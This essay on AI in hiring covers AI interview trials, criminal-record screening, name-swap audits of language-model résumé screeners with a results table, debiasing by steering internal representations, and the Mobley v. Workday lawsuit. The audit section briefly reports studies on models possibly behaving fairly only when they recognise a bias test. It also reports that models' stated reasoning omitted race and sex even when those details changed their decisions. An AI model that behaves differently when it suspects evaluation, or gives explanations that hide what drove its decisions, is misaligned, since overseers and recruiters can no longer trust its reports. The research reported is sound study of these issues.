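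The company judges its hiring by whether people start the job and stay at least a month. Recruiters had expected the AI to do worse, but 9.73% of the people assigned to it got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a 12% increase. Job starts rose by 18%, and the number of people still employed after a month rose by 17%.

Most of the gain came from making more offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were only 6% more likely to start the job. Together with the 12% increase in offers, this accounts for nearly all of the increase in starts (1.12 × 1.06 ≈ 1.19). But employers who make more offers usually accept weaker candidates, so it is impressive that the additional hires did not leave sooner.

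A month is a short time, and hires who stay may not work well. The revised version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), follows the hires into the job and reports no decline in their productivity. That addresses the most obvious worry but doesn't show that AI interviews led to better hires. The company's measures also miss some effects on applicants. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the software had technical problems in 7% of cases. But 3.3% of surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0% after a human one. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruiting company.

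In one experiment, 78% of applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked the human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on this experiment. In the model, having the choice leaves weaker applicants worse off than random assignment would, once employers treat the choice as information about ability.

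Another experiment used a target closer to Li and colleagues'. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared résumé screening with AI-led video interviews for about 37,000 people applying for junior developer jobs. Among those who reached the final human interview, 54% of the applicants selected through AI interviews passed, compared with 34% of those selected by résumé. Five months later, 23% of the first group and 18% of the second had new jobs. The AI process tended to select younger people with fewer credentials, which some would see as widening access but an older applicant might see as age bias. The AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes and only about a quarter of the people invited completed it, so the process may have partly selected people who wanted the job more or had more free time.

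Newer trials are designed to follow people after they are hired. *Hiring on Soft Skills or Qualifications* (Garlick, 2026) is a registered study of what happened after researchers changed how much weight a job platform's recommendations gave to soft skills or to qualifications. It will track retention, performance and wages, so it could show what each definition of a good applicant leads to. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) is a registered randomized trial of AI résumé screening that includes performance at work among its outcomes.

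### Whether a criminal record should count

A criminal record is one of the most disputed facts an employer can consider. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (Granik and Kulow, 2026) reports that nearly 80 million US adults, or one in three, have some kind of record, and that 60% of people who have been incarcerated are still unemployed a year after release.

Elmore (2020) writes in *Labor Redemption in Work Law* that many employers fear lawsuits for negligent hiring, in which a victim claims that the employer should have known a worker was dangerous. Experts on an Arnold Ventures podcast say that insurance for the business, or even a single good performance review from an earlier job, makes employers more willing to hire people with criminal records. If so, many employers are reacting to a lack of information or protection rather than a belief that a person with a conviction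 doesn't deserve the job.

How useful a criminal record is to an employer also depends on what the employer wants to predict. It may help predict another arrest but be of little use in predicting sales. If the employer wants to predict how long someone will stay, a record could count in that person's favor, since people with few other offers may stay longer. Few people would call that a good reason to hire someone.

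Wrongly rejecting someone with a criminal record harms the public as well as the applicant, because having a job makes reoffending less likely. Hiring that person can therefore be worth the risk for society even when it isn't for the employer, which is an argument for the public to pay for the insurance.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how employers should use criminal records. Some think a person who has served a sentence has been punished enough, and that losing jobs for years afterward is a second punishment that no court ordered. Others think employers have a duty to protect their customers and staff as well as the evidence allows. A common compromise is to consider only convictions related to the job, such as fraud for a bookkeeper. In *Implementing Fair and Transparent Candidate Screening*, Avery goes further, arguing that most jobs don't need a background check.

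Many US states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, named after the checkbox on application forms, which stop employers from asking about a criminal record until later in the hiring process. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one. But at companies that had to remove the question, white applicants' advantage in callbacks over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%, apparently because employers who could no longer see a record used race to guess whether an applicant had one.

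Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, found a similar pattern in actual employment. After these laws took effect, young Black men without a college degree were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Agan and Starr randomized the applicants' details but measured only callbacks. Doleac and Hansen measured jobs, but they compared places that adopted the laws at different times, so other local changes could have affected the result. Because each study largely avoids the other's weakness, together they make a good case that hiding records can hurt Black men who don't have one. Someone who wants to help people with records has to decide whether that harm is acceptable or look for a way to avoid it.

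Screening software may help, because an employer can withhold the applicant's name as well as the criminal record. But Vera Institute of Justice's *AI Hiring Tools Could Lock Out People with Conviction Histories* warns that such software could instead exclude these applicants. The danger is plausible because a five-year gap between jobs or a line about work in a prison can still reveal a deleted record. Amazon's repairs were uncertain for the same reason. People interviewed for Vera Institute of Justice's *The Challenge of Finding a Job After Prison* complain that prison work gets less credit than the same work outside, and a model trained on past hiring decisions would probably undervalue it too. An employer could test the software with pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap or the place of work.

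Another approach is to clear the record. OPB's *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (2026) describes clinics in Salt Lake County, Utah, where lawyers needed up to an hour per person to work out what was on a record and whether it could legally be removed. The clinics had to turn people away every night, so their organizer had the idea of building an app to do this work. Clearing a record can remove a conviction from a background check, but the years in prison still leave a gap on the résumé.

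## Language models as résumé screeners: what name-swapping tests find

Researchers have long tested employers for bias by sending them applications that differ only in the name. This is called a paired-name audit. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, giving some applicants names common among white Americans and others names common among Black Americans. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a smaller gap. It was 2.1 percentage points according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, or 1.6 points after an adjustment for employer and occupation, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

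Because the researchers assign the names, differences in skill can't explain the gap. The same method works on a language model.

### Fourteen models, one question

Gao and colleagues followed Kline, Rose and Walters's design as closely as they could. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings from large US companies and made up four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview.

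Only pairs with split answers carry information about the gap. If both candidates get a yes, or both get a no, the name made no difference. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and N the number of pairs. Then

gap = (b − c) / N

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. If names had no consistent effect, about half of the 1,396 split pairs should have favored white names, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

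In the table, positive gaps favor white names or men, and negative gaps favor Black names or women. A dagger marks gaps that could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

| Model | Year | Callback rate | Only white name called back | Only Black name called back | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
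| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37† | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
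| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40† | no data |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18† |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

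GPT-3.5-turbo favored white and male names, as human employers often have. None of the 13 later models clearly favored white names, and seven clearly favored Black ones. Most also favored women. Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is post-training, when developers correct a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) offers the same hypothesis for a similar result, but neither study tested it.

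The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it looks in the table, because only one of the models dates from before 2024. Comparing that model's gap with the human one in percentage points is also misleading. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap in the table, had a ratio of about 0.93.

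The callback rates range from 13% to 91% because the models had no instructions on how selective to be, so each set its own threshold, as Llama 3 did with the Dane County bail cases.

A small average gap can also hide many decisions that depended on the name. GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, but in 2,803 pairs, or 12%, it called back only one of the two candidates. It called back roughly 3,100 white-named candidates, and in 1,382 of those cases it rejected a Black-named candidate with the same record. The reverse happened about equally often, so the average gap stayed small. Some of these splits may be random, since models don't always answer the same request the same way. But an applicant who lost an interview this way has a complaint that the average doesn't capture, much like a Catalan prisoner whose rating depends on which of 78 formulas officials pick.

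### Why other audits disagree

Other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and other details, gave eight models the résumés and interview transcripts, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Most of the models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher, and GPT-3.5 was about average in this respect. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the request, left out the interviews, or changed the job's location to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

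An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored 80 or more (about 35% of applicants), Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get an interview than similar white men. The researchers later tested four more models, and according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favored women and most penalized Black men.

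This pattern is easy to miss when men's and women's scores are averaged. Black women scored about 0.16 points above white women, which offset half of the penalty for Black men and left an overall racial gap of 0.07 points. Gao and colleagues also pooled men and women when measuring racial gaps, so they could have missed a similar penalty.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two more studies of a single version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening while the other found none. So the reversal holds within Gao and colleagues' test, but a different test of the old model can produce the newer pattern. The studies used different names, résumés and requests, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

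An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked models to write emails telling applicants whether they had the job. The models often favored white applicants over Hispanic ones, but changing only the wording of the template could change how the groups ranked.

Results also depend on the task. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied models that turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. White names did better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. These percentages count how often each group came out ahead, not by how much, so they aren't directly comparable to a two-point gap in callbacks. But they are a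 good reason not to assume that every kind of screening software now favors Black applicants.

### Callbacks and pay

A model can favor women when it picks people to interview and men when it suggests a salary. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that the older models it tested were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less pay. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

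Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Racial differences varied more from model to model. But the male and female versions also differed in wording. A résumé might describe a woman as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man with the same work history as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

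In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the name line (name, title and pronouns) separately from the wording. They tested four models, each as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, and the male name line clearly raised it in four. The name line had no clear effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates in either role. This helps explain how GPT-4o-mini could favor women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callbacks but estimate about $900 more for the male versions here. An audit that changed only names would have missed most of that pay gap.

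### Newer models and the order of the list

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the models fictitious cases in hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap. The result is most convincing for hiring, where extra data ruled out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. But these figures are averages over five models, so they don't rule out a gap in one of them, such as the one-point gap Gao and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-397B.

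A model might treat everyone equally only because it recognizes the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same résumé under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also gave equal rankings when the résumés differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just reflect the otherwise identical text. The researchers then hid the comparison by mixing résumés of different quality. The models rarely described these requests as bias tests, and there was still no significant gap between names. This makes it less likely that the models treated the names equally only because they recognized the test.

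The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their names. The first person listed gained about 0.11 places. Roy and colleagues tested four other models and found that résumés did better when they came later. Two of those models chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. An employer can reduce the effect of order by having the model rank the applicants several times in different orders and averaging the results.

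Roy and colleagues also found no significant differences between groups of US names for three of their models, but found 29 for the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions.

### Attempts at repair

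Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the simplest fix, telling the model not to discriminate, worked in simple tests but often failed in more realistic ones. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. They suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture were causing the gaps, but the gaps remained after they removed those phrases.

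Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when those details changed. A recruiter reading the model's explanations would therefore probably not notice the bias.

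Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They then changed the model's internal state v at each step to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

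Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the state lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The change moves every applicant's state to that midpoint along the race direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

The repair also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black school. It lowered one model's score on a general-knowledge test by 3.7 points, but lowered the scores of two others by less than half a point. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

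Removing names is easier but less effective. In Gaebler and colleagues' study, removing them hardly changed the differences between groups of real applicants, and the models could still guess applicants' race and sex accurately from the remaining text. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers also pick up such clues.

### What a name swap leaves out

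A paired-name audit gives everyone the same qualifications, but real applicants' qualifications differ. A model could ignore names and still reject Black applicants more often because it gave too much weight to something less common among them, such as unpaid internships. An auditor has to compare real applicants to find that kind of disparity, as New York City's hiring audits do.

Gaebler and colleagues tried this with the Texas teachers. If a rating of 5 counted as success, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If a 4 was enough, it selected white applicants more often, and if a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. The sample was small and the differences were uncertain, but the results show that the employer's threshold can affect which group seems disadvantaged. They don't show whether the ratings were right, because nobody knows how well these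 people would have taught.

Swapping names also can't show whether a model is rewarding one group or penalizing the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. Some models scored the named résumés higher, whatever race the name suggested, and others scored them lower. Leaving off a name could therefore help or hurt an applicant, even if the model treats all named applicants alike.

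Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and co-authors (2025) in which a model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing résumés. Recruiters may also correct some of a model's mistakes, but they can't correct the rejection of someone whose application they never open.

### When many employers use the same model

Audits usually test one decision at a time, but people apply for many jobs. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. A good applicant who applies to all ten can expect an average of two wrong rejections, whether or not the employers' mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject that applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%.

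The number of mistakes alone gives no reason to prefer either arrangement, but anyone who thinks everyone should have a reasonable chance of finding work somewhere should strongly prefer independent mistakes.

Real hiring falls somewhere in between. Employers write different job descriptions and instructions, and human recruiters share prejudices too. But Gao and colleagues report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use software from Workday, the defendant in Mobley v. Workday. Using several models would help only with mistakes they don't share. The pay gap that Keita and colleagues found favored men in all five models, so spreading employers across those models would not cancel it out.

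One advantage of a shared model is that if auditors find a fault in it, the developer can fix it for every employer at once, which is impossible with thousands of individual recruiters.

### Whether a gap can be a correction

Suppose an employer's model selects Black applicants for interviews one percentage point more often than white applicants with the same résumés. Gao and colleagues consider this unfair, just as they would the reverse. A white applicant who loses an interview because of his name has been treated worse for a reason unrelated to his work, and he isn't responsible for what other employers have done. US law on disparate treatment protects him too.

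The opposing argument is based on outcomes across the whole job market. Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same record each apply to 50 employers. At 30 of them, people read the applications, and their callback rate is two percentage points higher for white names. The other 20 use a model whose callback rate is one point higher for Black names. The white applicant can then expect 30 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.4 more callbacks than the Black applicant. With a neutral model, the difference would be 0.6, so removing the model's bias would make the overall result less equal.

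An, Huang and colleagues make a similar point about sex when they suggest that GPT's preference for women could reduce existing bias. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that the preference might be an "affirmative-action-like effect". But an employer using affirmative action chooses whom to help and by how much, and can stop when the reason for it is gone. Nobody seems to have chosen these gaps, which range from zero to 12 points depending on the model and the instructions. In some tests, the models also disadvantage Black men, as human employers do. Even people who support correcting for discrimination therefore have good reason to object to doing it this way.

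Another defense of the gap is that equal résumés may not mean equal ability. If a Black applicant had to overcome more obstacles to get the same grades and jobs, the same record might be a sign of greater talent. An employer could test this by tracking how well its hires perform. If it were true, a model that slightly favored Black applicants would be more accurate. Some people would still object to using race, just as some object to Pennsylvania's extra point for men even though it improves the score.

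Karvonen and Marks's repair brings the gap close to zero, which is the right target if what matters is equal treatment in each decision. But as long as human employers still favor white names, the repair would also lose Black applicants some callbacks. Someone who accepts that loss can consistently argue that the remedy is to stop human discrimination, starting with paired-name audits of the company's own recruiters.

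## Mobley v. Workday: when unequal results are unlawful

Name-swapping tests check for unequal treatment of equally qualified applicants. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, US law also forbids some practices that treat everyone alike but reject one group more often. In Mobley v. Workday, filed in February 2023, a rejected applicant named Derek Mobley is trying to apply that doctrine to a company that sells hiring software rather than to the employers that use it. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far concern who may sue, under which laws, and whether they may sue together.

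### What Mobley alleges

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (Judge Rita Lin, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes Mobley's complaint. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job similar to the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Many employers also had him take personality tests, and he says people with anxiety and depression tend to do worse on them.

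The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him file an amended one. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the original gave few details about how he had applied and didn't explain whether the software used the employers' criteria or Workday's own.

When a company asks a court to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and considers whether they make the claim plausible. On that basis, Lin allowed the disparate impact claims for race, age and disability to go ahead in July 2024. She compared Mobley's experience to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. He may revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

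A long run of rejections can justify starting a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had the same independent chance of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

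(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. But if his chance was 3% each time, perhaps because he applied for very competitive jobs, the probability rises to about 5%. Among millions of applicants, many would have such a run even if the software were perfectly fair. To prove his case, Mobley needs records of how the software rated large numbers of people.

### When a vendor is responsible

Federal discrimination laws cover employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Lin agreed that Workday isn't an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. But she held that it could be an agent, because employers had allegedly let its software reject applicants or move them forward, which is traditionally the employer's job. She drew no distinction between software and a person doing that job.

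She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company has taken no part in the decision. Similarly, if a customer asks for applicants with an accounting license and Workday's software removes the rest, the customer has chosen the criterion. But if the software works out which skills a job needs and how well each résumé matches them, Workday has made part of the decision.

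Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The rejected applicants could still bring disparate impact claims against the employers, but they would have to sue employers one at a time and might never learn that the same software was behind all the rejections.

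### One case for thousands of applicants

Four more people over 40 joined Mobley, each saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday with almost no success. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let them notify others who might want to join the age claim. This group, called a collective, covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

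Lin treated the applicants as a group mainly because they had allegedly faced one "unified policy", Workday's recommendation system. One part of that system, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Lin told the two sides to work out whether anything below "strong" should count too. Their answer could affect whether a disparity appears. In the study of Texas teaching applicants, changing the rating that counted as success changed which group seemed disadvantaged.

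Lin held that applicants can ask for an order changing the software without showing that they would have got a job, or even that they were qualified, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later, when the court decides whether anyone should receive money.

Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and more than 15,000 did.

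### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, and their rulings bind courts in Illinois, Florida and four other states. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026, the trade publication HR Dive (2026) reported. She relied partly on *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*, a 2017 decision by the same California court. Workday said *Rabin* depended on deferring to a federal agency's reading of the law, which the Supreme Court has since told judges not to do. The court answered that it had not, as Chang (2026) recounts in the *Stanford Law Review Online*. In July, the court refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still reject the age claim later.

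In June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she thought the law could apply wherever the applicants live, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Workday didn't dispute that it does so, according to HR Dive. Under California law, Workday is also responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

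Lin also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes alleges that the software can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. But an employer may have an ordinary reason to care about gaps in employment.

Another ruling favored Workday. Workday had tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs wanted the data. On May 29, a magistrate judge held that the data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling protects companies that test their own software from having the results used against them, which may encourage testing, but it may also keep the best existing evidence about the tools secret.

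### Workday's defense

On September 14, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Lin will hear the two motions on March 9, 2027.

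Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each chooses which features to turn on and how to set them up. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Workday says two companies built these features and trained them on different data. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and would not give an opinion about what caused the rejections.

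These are serious objections to a joint case. If each employer's version works differently, a disparity at one is weak evidence of a disparity at another. The same facts could help Workday argue that it isn't an agent, because the more its customers decide, the more its software resembles a spreadsheet. But a feature that ranks people in much the same way for thousands of employers could have a common fault even if each employer uses the ranking differently.

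Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will naturally report rejections from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants at each kind. That is hard to do without the missing ages, though Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used instead.

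Workday also told HR Dive that it doesn't train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That would help Workday defend against a claim of intentional discrimination, but not one of disparate impact.

If Lin breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, and few people could afford to do that over a lost interview.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

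Title VII, the federal law against race and sex discrimination in employment, sets out the fullest version of the test. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative.

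Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company that has time for 500 interviews. The company's software picks the interviewees, and an alternative would pick a different 500.

| | Current software | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 300 | 270 |
| Women interviewed | 200 | 230 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Interviewees who would do the job well | 300 | 290 |

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a disparity was large enough to matter, so the current software would fail and the alternative would pass. Statistical tests instead assess whether chance could explain the disparity, which depends partly on the number of applicants. If a tool selected 30% of a million men and 29.8% of a million women, chance would be an unlikely explanation, although the impact ratio would be 0.99. If it selected 15 of 50 men and 9 of 50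 women, the ratio would be 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Someone has to decide which real differences are too small to be unlawful, and how much doubt is acceptable about whether a large difference is due to chance.

The second step requires judging how useful a practice must be. If half of all applicants would do the job well, random selection would give the company about 250 good interviewees, so the software finds 50 more. The company and a rejected woman might disagree about whether that gain is a necessity or only a convenience. If the company judges good work by managers' ratings and the managers prefer men, the software could pass this step because of the prejudice the law is meant to prevent.

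Under the alternative considered at the third step, 30 more women would get an interview, but the company would lose 10 good candidates. The women win if an alternative may work slightly less well than the current practice; otherwise, the company wins. Neither the statute nor the data can establish how many good candidates the company should have to lose so that more women get interviews.

The test resembles Hellman's view of error rates because it treats a disparity as grounds for suspicion, which the employer can answer. It does not require equal selection rates, calibration or equal error rates. The test is easier for employers to meet in age claims. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age is lawful, even if a less discriminatory alternative exists. Members of Mobley's age collective could therefore lose even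 if they prove a disparity.

### The fight over the doctrine

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). His reason, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, was that the doctrine forces employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. Before the order, the EEOC had supported Mobley in court.

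A president can't repeal a rule that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and private applicants can still sue. Even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In May 2025, Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted fewer federal cases and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

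The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the office thinks Title VII forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would change all three steps:

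- Applicants would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, not outside factors or other practices.
- Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that selection methods such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.
- An alternative would have to be equally effective.

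In the example above, the company would almost certainly win, because its software is helpful and the alternative finds 10 fewer good candidates. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but if they adopted its view, Mobley's race claim would probably fail, because Lin has already found no plausible allegation that Workday intended to discriminate. The opinion concerns Title VII, so it doesn't directly affect the age claim.

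The two sides disagree about what the doctrine is for. One holds that it helps catch employers who hide their motives. Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, had openly segregated its workers before Title VII took effect, so its diploma requirement looked suspicious. The other holds that a needless barrier is wrong whatever the motive, and the *Griggs* court itself said good intentions were no excuse. The disagreement matters especially for software, because a model can learn to penalize a group without anyone intending it.

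The New York Sun's *Unintentional Discrimination Is an Oxymoron* (2026) states one objection in its title. If discrimination means treating people worse because of a trait, an unintended disparity isn't discrimination. But that definition doesn't settle what the law should be, because someone who accepts it could still think a pointless requirement that shuts out most Black applicants should be illegal.

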